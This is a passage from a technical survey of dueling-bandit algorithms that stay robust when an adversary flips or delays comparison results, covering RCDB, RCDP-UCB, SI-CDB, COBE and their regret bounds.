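These tests measure tolerance for noise, though, and not for an adversary. If chance reverses each result with probability q, an arm that truly wins with probability 1/2 + Δ appears to win with probability

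(1 − q)(1/2 + Δ) + q(1/2 − Δ) = 1/2 + (1 − 2q)Δ.

Random flips shrink every gap by the same factor, 0.6 for 20% flips and 0.2 for 40%, so the best arm remains the best and the learner faces an honest problem with smaller gaps. In the Hard test, 40% flips reduce the gap between the two strongest arms from 0.026 to 0.005, and telling them apart takes 25 times as many duels. An adversary that reverses only arm 1's wins can make arm 2 look better, which random flips at a rate below 50% never do.

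The 2C bound can't explain the good results either. Reversing each result with probability 0.2 over a million rounds affects about 1.8 million of arm 1's nine million potential results, which makes the bound too large to be useful. The honest bound, applied to the smaller gaps that the flips produce, is much more useful. For ten arms with true gaps of 0.1, it limits regret on the flipped results to about 10,200, and dividing by 0.6 gives about 17,000 on the true preferences. At 40% flips, the worst-case bound is tighter, at about 63,000.

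### Contests among more than two arms

A search engine or recommender system can show more than two options at once and record only which one the user picks. Akash and colleagues extend best-of-both-worlds guarantees to this setting, in which the learner picks m arms, possibly with repeats, and observes the winner. They assume that the winner has the same distribution as the winner of a duel between two of the m entries chosen at random.

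When the goal is the Condorcet winner, the MetaDueling algorithm fills all m slots with copies of two arms chosen by Versatile-DB. If m is odd, a coin flip decides which arm gets the extra copy. With m = 4 and two copies each of arms 1 and 3, two randomly chosen entries are different arms two thirds of the time. Since arm 1 beats arm 3 with probability 0.70, it wins with probability 1/6 + (2/3) × 0.70, or about 0.63. Arm 1 is still favored, but its margin above 1/2 shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13.

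In general the gap shrinks by a factor β, which is m/(2(m − 1)) for even m and (m + 1)/(2m) for odd m. It never falls below 1/2, so the copies at most halve the gaps. MetaDueling passes the results to Versatile-DB unchanged, and the bounds follow:

- For preferences that change every round, regret is at most 8√(KT) + 2.
- For fixed preferences, regret is at most Σ (64 log T + 192)/Δ + 8 log T + 24 + 16√K.

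With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound for fixed preferences is about 97,000, just below the maximum possible regret of 100,000. Akash and colleagues start from a version of Versatile-DB's bound whose leading constants are four times those in Saha and Gaillard's theorem. Saha and Gaillard's constants would give about 24,400.

They also prove lower bounds of order √(KT) and Σ log T/Δ, so larger contests don't improve the rates. This follows from the assumption about winners, under which a contest reduces to one random duel and so can't give the learner more information than a duel it chose itself. Larger contests might help under a different model of how people choose from a list.

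They also assume a weaker adversary than the one Versatile-DB can handle. The same arm must have at least an even chance against every other arm in every round, so the adversary can change the margins but can't make the best arm lose on average. The attacks on early algorithms break this condition.

Akash and colleagues prove no results about corrupted feedback, but a bound for MetaDueling follows easily from Saha and Gaillard's theorem. If C is the number of reversed contests between the Condorcet winner and another arm, Versatile-DB's regret on the shrunken gaps includes a term of 2C. Converting back to the original gaps at most doubles that term, to 4C.

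### The Borda winner in larger contests

A Condorcet winner often doesn't exist, particularly when preferences change over time. This is the starting point of Hu, Zhang and Kong, in *Best-of-three-worlds Analysis for Dueling Bandits with Borda Winner*, which seeks a unified guarantee for ordinary duels with the Borda winner as the goal. Akash and colleagues have a separate algorithm for larger contests, SA-MiDEX, which revives the older approach of assuming honest feedback and watching for trouble:

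1. Play every ordered pair of arms in turn to estimate the preference matrix. With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, this takes about 22,000 rounds.
2. Play each remaining arm against random opponents, and drop an arm once its Borda score is clearly below another's. When only one arm remains, play it against itself.
3. Throughout step 2, play a random pair with probability K log t/t, and compare each pair's results with the estimates from step 1.
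4. If any pair's results have drifted too far, switch permanently to an algorithm like Dueling-EXP3.

For honest feedback, the stated regret is of order K² log(KT) + K log² T + Σ K log(KT)/Δ², where Δ is now the gap in Borda score. For adversarial feedback, it is of order K√(T log(KT)) + K^(1/3)T^(2/3)(log K)^(1/3). The T^(2/3) dependence matches the lower bound that Saha and colleagues proved for adversarial duels.

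The constants are large. With ten arms and Borda gaps of 0.1, the proof allows up to 15 million plays of an arm before dropping it, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a run of a million rounds.

The proof for adversarial feedback also has a gap. It counts only the preference changes that appear in the duels the algorithm plays, but once a single arm remains, the algorithm plays that arm almost exclusively. In an example with ordinary duels, ten arms and a billion rounds, arm 1 beats every other arm 90% of the time, and the others are evenly matched. The algorithm settles on arm 1 well before round 50 million. If the adversary then swaps the roles of arms 1 and 2, step 3 will play each ordered pair only about six more times in the rest of the run, but the alarm needs hundreds of surprising results on one pair to go off. The algorithm therefore stays with arm 1, and its regret is about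 400 million, compared with a stated bound of about 4.4 million before constants.

False alarms are also a problem. In a run of that length, the estimates from step 1 rest on about 360 duels per pair and are typically off by about 0.03. This error causes an apparent drift that grows in proportion to the number of later duels, while the alarm level grows only with the square root of that number. After about a million duels between two arms, the drift reaches the alarm level even if nothing has changed. With Borda gaps of 0.05, dropping the losing arms can take longer than that, so the bound for honest feedback is also in doubt.

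The permanent switch makes SA-MiDEX vulnerable to corruption. At T = 1,000,000, about a thousand false results in duels between two evenly matched arms are enough to set off the alarm just after step 1. SA-MiDEX would then explore at the rate meant for a full adversary for the rest of the run, even if every later result were honest.

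## Weighting comparisons by uncertainty when options are many (2022–2026)

Versatile-DB's bounds grow with the number of arms K and assume a single preference matrix for the whole run. Both are problems for a system that answers requests, because each request can bring thousands of possible responses of its own. With 1,000 arms and a million rounds, the worst-case bound of 4√(KT) is about 126,000, which is below the largest possible regret of 500,000. But if there are 100 kinds of request, each with a different best arm, a learner that treats each kind as a separate problem has 10,000 rounds per problem. The bound for each problem is then about 12,650, which is above the largest possible regret of 5,000. If no request repeats, each problem lasts one round and the learner can't use what it has learned.

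The linear reward model from the first section avoids this problem because the d weights θ that turn an arm's known features into its reward are the same in every context. A duel between two answers to one request therefore teaches the learner something about the answers to the next. Di and colleagues also assume that each arm's feature vector has length at most 1 and that θ has length at most B, so rewards lie between −B and B, and two arms' rewards differ by at most 2B.

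The model helps only if d is much smaller than K. It can represent any K arms with fixed rewards by giving each arm its own feature, so that d = K, but the bounds below grow like d√T. For ten such arms over a million rounds, d√T is 10,000, while √(KT) is about 3,200.

### What one false result can do

A duel between arms a and b gives information only about the difference between their features, z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b). If two answers differ only in length, for example, the duel tests the weight on length and nothing else. To keep track of what it has tested, the learner stores a d × d matrix:

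V = λI + κ Σ wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ

The sum runs over past duels, wᵢ is the weight the learner gives duel i, I is the identity matrix, and λ = 1/B² is a constant that keeps V invertible. The uncertainty of a new duel is u(z) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z), which is large when the learner has seen few duels in which the arms differed in a similar way.

For example, with a logistic link and B = 1, κ is about 0.105 and λ is 1. If z has length 1 and points in a direction the learner has never tested, the uncertainty is 1. It falls to 0.70 after ten duels in that direction at full weight, and to 0.097 after a thousand.

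False results do the most harm where uncertainty is high. In an unweighted fit, a flipped result can shift the estimated reward difference for its own duel by roughly u². This shift is about 0.5 after ten similar duels, but less than 0.01 after a thousand. A strong adversary can save its flips for the most uncertain comparisons.

In 2022, He and colleagues dealt with this problem in ordinary bandits with linear rewards by giving uncertain observations less weight. Some earlier algorithms had corruption terms that grew with T, such as dC√T, while theirs is of order dC. With d = 5, C = 100 and a million rounds, these terms are 500,000 and 500 before constants and logarithms. Di and colleagues adapted the idea to duels in an algorithm called Robust Contextual Dueling Bandits (RCDB).

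### RCDB round by round

RCDB needs to know κ and two constants, α and β, whose values depend on C. In each round it does the following:

1. Estimate θ from all past duels by weighted maximum likelihood. The estimate solves λθ + Σ wᵢ[σ(zᵢ·θ) − oᵢ]zᵢ = 0, where oᵢ is 1 if the learner saw the first arm win duel i and 0 if it saw the second arm win.
2. Look at the context and give every pair of arms a score. The score is the sum of the two arms' estimated rewards plus β times the uncertainty of a duel between them. Play the pair with the highest score.
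3. Observe the result, which the adversary may have flipped.
4. Give the duel the weight w = min{1, α/u(z)}, and add it to the record.

Without the weights, step 1 would be a standard fit, which picks the θ that makes the observed results most likely, with a small penalty on large values of θ.

In step 2, the leading arm paired with itself has no uncertainty, so it gets no bonus. Another pair scores higher only if β times its uncertainty exceeds the total amount by which its two arms' estimated rewards fall below the leader's. For example, if a rival's estimated reward is 0.1 below the leader's, RCDB may keep comparing the two while β times the pair's uncertainty is above 0.1.

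The weight in step 4 depends on which arms were compared and what the learner had already tested, but not on which arm won. RCDB therefore doesn't try to detect false results. It gives an honest result and a false one from the same duel the same weight, and only limits how much either can matter.

The number of arms affects the amount of computation, though it doesn't appear in the regret bound. With k arms and d features, step 2 scores about k² pairs, and each score takes on the order of d² operations. For 1,000 arms and 50 features, that is about 2.5 billion operations per round. Di and colleagues assume that the learner can find the best pair, as earlier work on linear bandits with very many arms also does.

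### How the cap limits the damage

Di and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated reward difference between any two arms is off by at most β times that pair's uncertainty, in every round. Here

β = √λ·B + √(d log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ) + αC.

The first term comes from the penalty on large θ, the second from the randomness of honest duels, and the third from the false results. Flipping the result of duel i changes the equation in step 1 by wᵢzᵢ. The size of this change, measured with the matrix V, is wᵢu(zᵢ), which the weight keeps at or below α. Later duels can only make it smaller, so C flips contribute at most αC, whichever duels the adversary chooses.

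If the learner knows C, it can set α = √d/(C√κ). With d = 5, B = 1 and C = 100, α is about 0.069 and αC is about 6.9. Over a million rounds with δ = 0.05, the term for honest noise is about 28.9, so allowing for 100 false results widens the margin of error by less than a quarter. The same is true for any other C, because αC stays constant.

Without weights, the contribution from false results would grow with C. If the adversary flips the first results of the run and all those duels test the same direction, 100 flips could add 29.5 to the margin and 10,000 flips could add 308.

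This weighting also makes RCDB learn more slowly from uncorrupted comparisons. In this example, the first duel in a new direction gets a weight of only 0.069. A new duel counts in full only after about 3,700 duels have tested that direction.

### The regret bound

With known C, the regret of RCDB is at most of order

(d√T + dC)/κ

up to logarithms, with high probability. Regret here is measured in rewards, with each round adding 2r* − r(a) − r(b).

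The proof first uses the rule for picking pairs. The best arm is always available, so RCDB could have played it against arm a or arm b. The pair it chose, a and b, must therefore have scored at least as high as either of those pairs. Combining these two inequalities with the margin of error bounds the round's regret by 2βu(z). Regret in a round can be large only if the duel was uncertain, and such a duel also gives RCDB information.

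The remaining question is how much uncertainty RCDB can encounter over the run. Every duel enlarges V in the direction that it tested, and there are only d independent directions. As a result, the sum of w·u² over all rounds is at most of order d log T/κ, leaving aside a few early rounds in which the uncertainty is very large. The proof applies this limit separately to two groups of rounds:

- **Rounds at full weight.** Here w = 1, so the sum of u² is at most of order d log T/κ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of u is at most of order √(T·d log T/κ). Multiplying by β, which is of order √(d/κ) up to logarithms, gives d√T/κ.
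- **Down-weighted rounds.** Here w = α/u, which means that u = w·u²/α. The sum of u is then at most of order d log T/(ακ), with no factor of √T. Multiplying by β and inserting the value of α gives dC/κ.

Corruption adds to the regret bound only in the down-weighted rounds, and the total it adds grows logarithmically with T. In the unweighted fit, the margin of error grows with C, so C multiplies √T in the bound.

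The constants in the proof are large. With d = 5, B = 1, C = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound at a million rounds is about 5.3 million, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 4 million. At a hundred million rounds the bound is about 51 million, roughly an eighth of the maximum. The bound also grows like √T even when all the feedback is honest and the best arm is far ahead, while Versatile-DB's regret then grows only like log T.

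### A matching lower bound, and how κ enters it

Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower order of regret for every link function. They start with a link that is linear with slope 1 near zero and use two separate constructions.

For the √T term, each of the d weights in θ is either Δ or −Δ, where Δ = √(d/T)/20. The learner has to find the sign of each weight from duels that are almost coin flips. With d = 5 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, Δ is about 0.0001. For some choice of signs, regret is at least d√T/40, which is 125 here.

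The argument for the corruption term uses d arms, each with its own feature. One arm has a reward of 1/4 and the others have 0, so the good arm wins three quarters of its duels. In the first C duels that include the good arm, the adversary replaces the result with a coin flip. Until it stops, every pair of arms looks evenly matched.

Suppose d = 20 and C = 100. The first dC/4 = 500 duels have 1,000 places, so at most ten arms can have played 100 times or more. If the good arm is not among them, the adversary hasn't had to stop yet. The learner has played the good arm in fewer than 100 rounds and lost 1/2 in each of the others, for a total loss of more than 200. In general the loss is of order dC. The adversary needs to see the duel to do this, because it interferes only when the good arm takes part.

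The proof introduces κ by flattening the link function by a factor of κ and stretching every arm's feature vector by 1/κ. This leaves the chances of winning unchanged but makes all rewards, and therefore regret, 1/κ times larger. However, the upper bound assumes feature vectors of length at most 1, and the stretched vectors are longer, with length 10 at κ = 0.1. As written, the two theorems therefore cover different problems.

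A modified construction closes this gap. For the √T term, stretching θ instead of the features is enough, because θ is so short in that construction that it stays within the limit B when T is large. For the corruption term, the features keep length 1 and the good arm has a reward of B. With a linear link of slope κ, the good arm beats the others with probability 1/2 + κB. The adversary can make it look average by reversing some of its wins, which takes only κB false results per duel on average. With κ = 0.1 and B = 1, the good arm wins 60% of the time, and 100 false results hide it for about 1,000 duels instead of 100. The regret is again of order dC/κ if the run is long enough.

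### The logistic link and RCDB-S

The lower bound uses a link function with the same slope everywhere. The logistic link is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. At 2B, the largest reward difference the model allows, its slope falls to κ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)), which shrinks exponentially as B grows.

A second algorithm, RCDB-S, takes advantage of the steeper part of the curve. The table compares the factors that multiply d√T in the two bounds, without constants and logarithms:

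| B | κ | RCDB: 1/κ | RCDB-S: B^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 57 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 405 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 11.2 |

RCDB treats every duel as if it took place on the flattest part of the link, which is why κ multiplies the sum in V. But once the learner is doing well, both arms in a duel are close to the best one, so the reward difference between them, which never exceeds the round's regret, is small. The link's slope near zero is about 1/4, so with B = 3 such a duel is about 100 times as informative as RCDB assumes.

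The learner doesn't know the true reward difference, so RCDB-S works with a cautious estimate:

1. Add the margin of error to the estimated reward difference. With high probability, the true difference is no larger than this sum.
2. Compute the slope of the logistic curve at that point, but use κ if the slope is lower than κ.
3. Add the duel to a second matrix, using this slope in place of κ, and base the bonus for uncertain pairs on the second matrix.

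For example, if the estimated difference is 0.3 and the margin is 0.2, RCDB-S uses the slope at their sum, 0.5, which is 0.235. With B = 3, the duel counts 95 times as much as it would in RCDB. The weights that limit the effect of corruption still come from the original matrix V.

The regret of RCDB-S is at most of order

dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ).

The last term comes from the early rounds, when the learner still plays arms that are far apart. It grows with T only through logarithms, but it can be very large. With d = 5 and B = 3, it is about 37 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with no corruption, RCDB-S then has the smaller bound only after about 350 million rounds, compared with about 3,500 when B = 1.

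The corruption term keeps κ and gains a factor of B. Di and colleagues explain that a strong adversary can wait to corrupt duels where the link function is nearly flat. Suppose B = 3 and one arm's reward exceeds another's by 6, so the weaker arm wins about once in 405 duels. A learner that observes one upset in 405 duels correctly estimates the difference at 6.0, but a single flip that adds a second upset lowers the estimate to 5.3. Between two evenly matched arms, one flip in 405 duels shifts the estimate by only about 0.01.

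This shows why the analysis keeps κ, but it doesn't prove that κ is unavoidable for every algorithm. The lower bound relies on a link that is equally flat everywhere, and the paper has no matching result for the logistic link. An algorithm that avoided very lopsided duels might do better.

### Simulations with four kinds of attack

Di and colleagues tested RCDB in runs of 2,000 rounds, averaging the regret over ten runs. There were five features and 32 arms, which were the corners of a five-dimensional cube, scaled to length 1. The link was logistic and θ was a random vector of length 2. The context never changed. The adversary could flip 45 results, or about 2% of them, and it used them in one of four ways:

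| Attack | What the adversary does until its 45 flips run out |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Flips every result from the first round on |
| Random | Flips each result with a fixed probability |
| Adversarial | Flips a result only if the arm with the higher reward won |
| Misleading | Picks a losing arm and makes sure that it wins all its duels |

Only the last two attacks depend on which arms the learner has chosen. The adversarial attack uses early flips more efficiently because it doesn't waste any on upsets that were already misleading by chance.

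The comparison included three algorithms designed for honest feedback in the linear model. MaxInP keeps a set of arms that could still be the best and plays the most uncertain pair among them. CoLSTIM plays its estimated best arm against that arm's toughest competitor, with a bonus for uncertainty. MaxPairUCB picks pairs by the same rule as RCDB but gives all duels the same weight, so comparing the two isolates the effect of weighting.

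RCDB had the lowest regret under all four attacks. CoLSTIM came closest under the greedy and random attacks, but the misleading attack affected it more than it affected any other algorithm. The adversarial attack led to significantly higher regret because it gave the learner only wrong results at the start of the run. In another test, which gave the greedy adversary between 20 and 200 flips, regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of flips, and RCDB's stayed well below that of the other algorithms.

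The other algorithms were tuned separately for each attack, which makes the comparison harder for RCDB, but RCDB's settings used the true value of C, which a real system would rarely know. The tests also don't confirm the size of the bound. With θ of length 2, κ is about 0.018 and (d√T + dC)/κ is about 25,000 before constants and logarithms, while regret over 2,000 rounds can't exceed 16,000. RCDB evidently does better than its theorem guarantees, at least on small problems with a fixed context. The tests did not include RCDB-S.

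### Late results and context that arrives afterwards

RCDB assumes that the learner sees each result before the next round and knows all the relevant features in advance. Neither assumption holds for a food delivery service, where the customer's feedback may arrive hours later and may depend on the temperature of the food, which is unknown at the time of the order. Oh's algorithm, RCDP-UCB, handles both problems in addition to corruption.

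Some features, which Oh calls post-serving context, appear only after the choice. RCDP-UCB trains a small neural network to predict them from the features available beforehand. It then plays the arm with the highest predicted reward against a challenger chosen optimistically, using a score that includes a bonus for uncertainty.

RCDP-UCB treats a missing result much like a false one. If each missing result can shift the estimate only by an amount proportional to α, limiting how many are missing at once also limits their combined effect. An adversary that controls the delays has a total budget of Λ rounds of delay. Keeping n results outstanding at once uses at least n²/2 of that budget, so with Λ = 10,000 at most 141 results can be missing at once. If the delays are random with mean μ, the number missing is of order μ.

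The delay therefore enters the bound as a quantity D, equal to √Λ for adversarial delays and μ for random ones. The weights use α = √d/(C + D). With κ treated as a constant, and if the late features are simple to predict, regret is of order

d(√T + C + D).

The algorithm can be run without knowing whether the delays are random or adversarial, but setting α requires knowing the combined size of C and D.

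RCDP-UCB measures uncertainty from all the duels it has played, including those whose results haven't arrived, since it knows which arms met as soon as it plays them. The damage from false results and from delays then adds up instead of multiplying. A more direct extension of RCDB would use only the duels whose results have arrived, and Oh shows that the usual analysis then leads to a term containing the product C·D. With C = 25 and D = 100, that product is 2,500, while the sum is 125.

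The bound depends heavily on how hard the late features are to predict. If the prediction error shrinks like t^(−a), the bound gains a term that grows like T^(1−a). A linear relationship gives a = 1/2, so this term is of order √T like the rest. If the relationship is only assumed to be continuous with a bounded rate of change, and it depends on ten features, then a = 1/12 and the term is T^(11/12), or about 316,000 at a million rounds before any factors of d. The theorem also assumes that the predictor learns from independent samples, but in practice it learns from arms the algorithm selected.

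When there are no late features, the lower bound is of order (d√T + dC)/κ plus a term for delays. With a budget of 10,000, an adversary can hold back every result from the first 140 rounds, so the learner has to choose without feedback in those rounds. For random delays, the lower and upper bounds match if κ is constant, while for adversarial delays they differ by a factor of √d.

Oh's simulations had ten arms, 25 false results and 2,000 rounds, with either an adversarial delay budget of 10,000 or a mean delay of 100. RCDP-UCB had lower regret than RCDB and the three algorithms from RCDB's tests, both without late features and when every algorithm learned to predict them. Its lower regret without late features suggests that the larger allowance in the weights helps by itself. RCDP-UCB also did best on three real datasets, including one of spam emails. There, the arms were 30 randomly drawn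 records, and their class labels determined the rewards. A linear reward was only an approximation in these tests on real data.

### Rewards that are not linear

RCDB's largest restriction is that the reward must be a linear function of known features. Di and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards, such as those computed by a neural network, to future work. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) remove this restriction for uncorrupted feedback. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, uses the logistic link and works with any given set of possible reward functions that includes the true one. They use "saturation" for what happens on the flat part of the link, where duels reveal little.

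In each round, SI-CDB does the following:

1. Find the reward function r₁ that best fits all past results, and choose the arm a that r₁ ranks highest in the current context.
2. List all the reward functions that fit the past results almost as well as r₁.
3. Search over these functions r and all arms b for the combination that maximizes 2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a). Play a against b.

Because r₁(a) is the same for every combination, step 3 amounts to maximizing r₁(b) plus twice the disagreement between r and r₁ about the gap between a and b. The algorithm therefore chooses an opponent that is probably good but whose gap from a is still uncertain.

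The proof works because the numbers 2, −1 and −2 remove the best arm, which the learner doesn't know, from the calculation. A round's regret is then at most the error of r₁ on the reward gap between the two arms played, plus twice the error of the function that the algorithm picked in step 3.

The proof then treats rounds with small errors separately from the others. If both errors are small, the round's regret is small, so the two arms have similar rewards and the link is steep there. These rounds contribute the √T term. The other rounds can involve very flat parts of the link, but the proof shows that their number grows only like a power of log T when rewards are linear.

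With linear rewards, the regret is of order d√(BT) + d²B²/κ². The leading term has a factor of √B instead of the B^1.5 in RCDB-S, which is 1.7 instead of 5.2 at B = 3. The second term is about as large as in RCDB-S, at roughly 37 million for d = 5 and B = 3. The algorithm can also be slow because step 3 searches over arms and reward functions together. Zhang and colleagues suggest faster approximations, but their guarantee assumes an exact search.

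SI-CDB's model does not allow for false results, and flips can push the true reward function off the list in step 2. Lengthening the list could prevent this. Each flip changes a function's fit, compared with the true one's, by at most 4B, so an allowance of 4BC would keep the true function on the list. But in the linear case this would add about √(dBCT) to the regret, with C multiplying T under the square root. It would also add a term of order dB²C/κ². RCDB avoids both terms by limiting each duel's influence before it enters the fit, but its weights rely on the matrix V, which exists only when rewards are linear.

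## Attackers who see the duel, and corruption of unknown size (2022–2026)

RCDB and RCDP-UCB need the corruption level C, or an upper bound on it, as an input. Winner Isolation With Recourse and Versatile-DB don't, yet their regret also grows only in proportion to C. In October 2026, Di and Gu still assumed that the learner knows C when they studied linear rewards that an adversary changes every round.

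RCDB differs from Winner Isolation With Recourse and Versatile-DB mainly in when the adversary acts, rather than in its handling of contexts and features. The latter two face an adversary that commits to its corruption before the learner draws its arms at random, while RCDB faces one that acts after seeing the duel and its true result.

### Versatile-DB against an attacker who waits

In an example run of a million rounds, arm 1 is better than arm 2 by 0.1, and an attacker uses the disguise from the section on early algorithms to make arm 2 look better by 0.1. This takes an average of 0.2 false results per duel between the two arms.

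A weak adversary has to do this in every round, which brings C to about 200,000. The 2C bound then exceeds the largest possible regret, 100,000, so it gives no useful guarantee.

A strong adversary sees which arms are dueling before it decides whether to corrupt the result. Versatile-DB cannot distinguish the disguised run from an uncorrupted run in which arm 2 is better, and in such a run its expected regret is at most about 750. Each duel between the two arms adds 0.05 to that regret, so Versatile-DB plays at most 15,000 of them on average, and the adversary needs at most 3,000 false results. The regrets under the true and the disguised preferences add up to 0.1 per round, so the true regret is at least 99,250. If the 2C bound held against this adversary, the true regret could not exceed about 6,750.

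The same calculation works for any algorithm. If an algorithm's regret on such a pair is R without corruption, it plays at most 2R/Δ duels between the two arms on average. Disguising each duel takes 2Δ false results on average, so 4R are enough, whatever the gap. RMED's regret is close to the minimum of 34, and 137 false results defeated it. An algorithm that doesn't know C and must withstand C false results from a strong adversary will therefore have a regret of roughly C/4 or more even without corruption.

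### Why no algorithm can have both

In 2022, He and colleagues proved a general version of this for ordinary bandits with linear rewards. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most R on every problem with uncorrupted feedback, a strong adversary with a budget of order R/d can make the algorithm's regret proportional to T. The lowest possible worst-case R is of order d√T, so an algorithm that is near-optimal on uncorrupted feedback can have linear regret once C reaches order √T.

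The proof compares two runs with d arms and no noise. Each arm has its own feature.

1. In the first run, feedback is honest. Arm 1 has a reward of 1/4 and every other arm has 1/8. Playing one of the others adds 1/8 to regret, so the learner plays them at most 8R times in total, on average. At least one of them, say arm 2, gets at most 8R/(d − 1) of those plays on average. In at least half of all runs, it gets fewer than 16R/(d − 1).
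2. In the second run, arm 2 has a reward of 3/8 and is the best arm. Whenever the learner plays it, the adversary lowers the observed reward to 1/8. The learner sees the same rewards as in the first run, so it plays arm 2 just as rarely.

Hiding arm 2 uses 1/4 of a unit of corruption per play. With d = 5, T = 1,000,000 and R = d√T = 5,000, in at least half of all runs the learner plays arm 2 fewer than 20,000 times, so a corruption budget of 5,000 is enough to hide it throughout. In those runs the learner loses at least 1/8 in each of the remaining 980,000 rounds, or at least 122,500 in total.

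The arms and their true rewards never change in this proof, so the limit applies to a fixed set of arms as well as to changing contexts. Di and colleagues extend the limit to duels by citing the theorem. The two-arm calculation above supports this extension because it uses only wins and losses.

The theorem restricts only algorithms that do well on honest feedback. He and colleagues point out that an algorithm with higher regret on honest feedback, such as T^0.75, may still have sublinear regret when C is larger than √T. At a million rounds, T^0.75 is about 31,600. An algorithm can therefore gain protection by accepting more regret on honest feedback, but its designer has to choose how much before knowing whether an attack is coming.

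### A tolerance threshold

Both papers let the user make that decision with a single number, a threshold C̄ that takes the place of the unknown C. In RCDB, this changes only α, the cap on each duel's influence. There are two cases:

- If C is at most C̄, regret is at most of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ, up to logarithms, with high probability.
- If C is larger than C̄, the theorem guarantees only that regret is of order T, which is true of any algorithm.

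The first bound depends on C̄ and not on the true C, so protection against corruption makes the bound larger even if no result is corrupted. The table shows the bound for d = 5 and a million rounds, leaving out κ, constants and logarithms.

| Threshold C̄ | As a share of all rounds | d√T + dC̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 5,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 55,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 505,000 |

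At C̄ = √T, which is 1,000 here, the two terms are equal, so the bound is twice what it would be with no protection, and its order is unchanged. A higher threshold makes the second term dominate. By He and colleagues' theorem, no algorithm with honest regret of order d√T can tolerate corruption of a higher order than √T, so this threshold is the best possible up to constants and logarithms. Gradient methods, covered in the next section, involve a similar trade-off.

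The constants can still matter. With B = 1, raising C̄ from 100 to 1,000 lowers α from 0.069 to 0.0069. In the previous section's example, a new duel counted in full only after about 3,700 duels had tested the same direction. With the smaller α, that number rises to about 400,000, so a learner that spread a million duels evenly over five directions would never count a duel in full.

The tolerated share of false results also shrinks as the run gets longer. √T is 1% of the rounds at T = 10,000 but 0.01% at T = 100,000,000. If 1% of comparisons are false, C passes √T after 10,000 rounds. Knowing C would not make regret sublinear in that case, since dC also grows in proportion to T, but the regret bound would still be lower when the share of false results is lower.

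RCDB doesn't necessarily fail as soon as C exceeds C̄. In the example, its margin of error includes 6.9 for false results and 28.9 for the randomness of honest duels. If C is twice C̄, false results can contribute up to 13.8. The error from randomness rarely reaches 28.9, so the estimates may well stay within the margin, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extended the weighting idea to nonlinear rewards, using any given set of possible reward functions. Their measure of uncertainty compares how far two functions differ on a new observation with how far they differ on past ones, so it doesn't need the matrix V. When the learner knows C, regret is of order √(T·D·log N) + D·C. N is roughly the number of functions needed to approximate the whole set, and D, the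 eluder dimension, measures how long a sequence of observations can be when none is predictable from the earlier ones. This algorithm also needs C, because the adversary acts after seeing the learner's choice. The method uses numerical rewards, so it doesn't directly make SI-CDB robust.

### COBE

Setting the threshold requires a guess at C. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) avoids this guess when the adversary is weak. Its method, COBE, runs several copies of an algorithm that needs C, each assuming a different value. In every round, a randomly drawn copy chooses.

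With a million rounds, the assumed values start at 1,024, near √T, and double up to 1,048,576, giving 11 copies. The copy with the lowest value runs in about half the rounds, the next in about a quarter, and the last in about one in 2,048.

As in the layered algorithm of Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, a copy that seldom runs receives little of the corruption. The copy that assumes C = 65,536 runs in one round out of 128 on average, so it has to tolerate only about 512 units, plus an allowance for chance. COBE sets each copy's probability of running so that every copy has to tolerate about the same amount.

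COBE then uses the cautious copies to check the others:

1. It divides each copy's total reward by the copy's share of the rounds. This estimates what the copy would have earned by running all the time.
2. It looks for a copy that has fallen behind a more cautious one by more than chance and the copies' regret bounds can explain. If it finds one, the lowest assumption must be too low.
3. It drops the copy with the lowest assumption and restarts the others.

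With high probability, this test raises no alarm as long as the true C is below the lowest assumed value. If C is higher and there is still no alarm, every copy earns nearly as much reward as one with the correct assumption, so the wrong assumptions do little harm. If the original algorithm's regret is of order d√T + dC when it is given C, COBE achieves the same order without being given C, up to logarithmic factors. He and colleagues note that COBE can run copies of their own weighted algorithm.

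COBE alone can't achieve logarithmic regret, even when its copies would on their own. For problems where the best choice is always the same, Wei and colleagues add a second stage to form G-COBE. This stage takes the choice that the least cautious copy made most often and tests it against an algorithm that may pick any other. Regret is then of order C plus the smaller of √T and 1/Δ, up to logarithms and factors for the size of the problem.

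All of this depends on the adversary not knowing which copy will run. RCDB chooses its pair by a fixed rule, so an adversary that acts first can still predict the pair, but COBE draws a copy at random, which makes its choice unpredictable. An adversary that sees the choice before acting can often tell which copy made it, because the copies tend to choose differently.

Suppose C is 50,000. The copies that assume corruption of 65,536 or more run in only about 15,000 of the million rounds. A weak adversary would have to spread its corruption over all the rounds, so only about 760 units would reach these copies. A strong adversary could corrupt every one of their rounds and have 35,000 units left for the rest, leaving no reliable copy to check the others against. By He and colleagues' theorem, a better test could not solve this problem without giving up near-optimal regret on honest feedback.

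COBE is also hard to apply to duels because it requires a reward from every round, and the result of a duel doesn't show whether both arms were good. A version for duels would have to compare the copies another way, perhaps by playing one copy's arm against another's.

### Altering only the duel that was played

The impossibility result is about the worst case over all problems. *Dueling Bandit*, by Lyu, Yang and colleagues, examines how much damage a strong adversary can do to one widely used algorithm, RUCB, assuming a fixed set of K arms and a Condorcet winner. The attacker can only reverse the result of the duel that RUCB plays. It tries to make RUCB settle on a target arm it chooses, which can be the worst one, and it doesn't need to know the preference matrix.

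With high probability, RUCB plays the target against itself in all but order K² log T rounds, so the learner's regret is linear in T. The attacker falsifies only order K log T results. The proof relies on RUCB's own guarantee, which applies because the altered results look genuine, as in the two-arm disguise. RUCB therefore finds the target as efficiently as it would find a real Condorcet winner.

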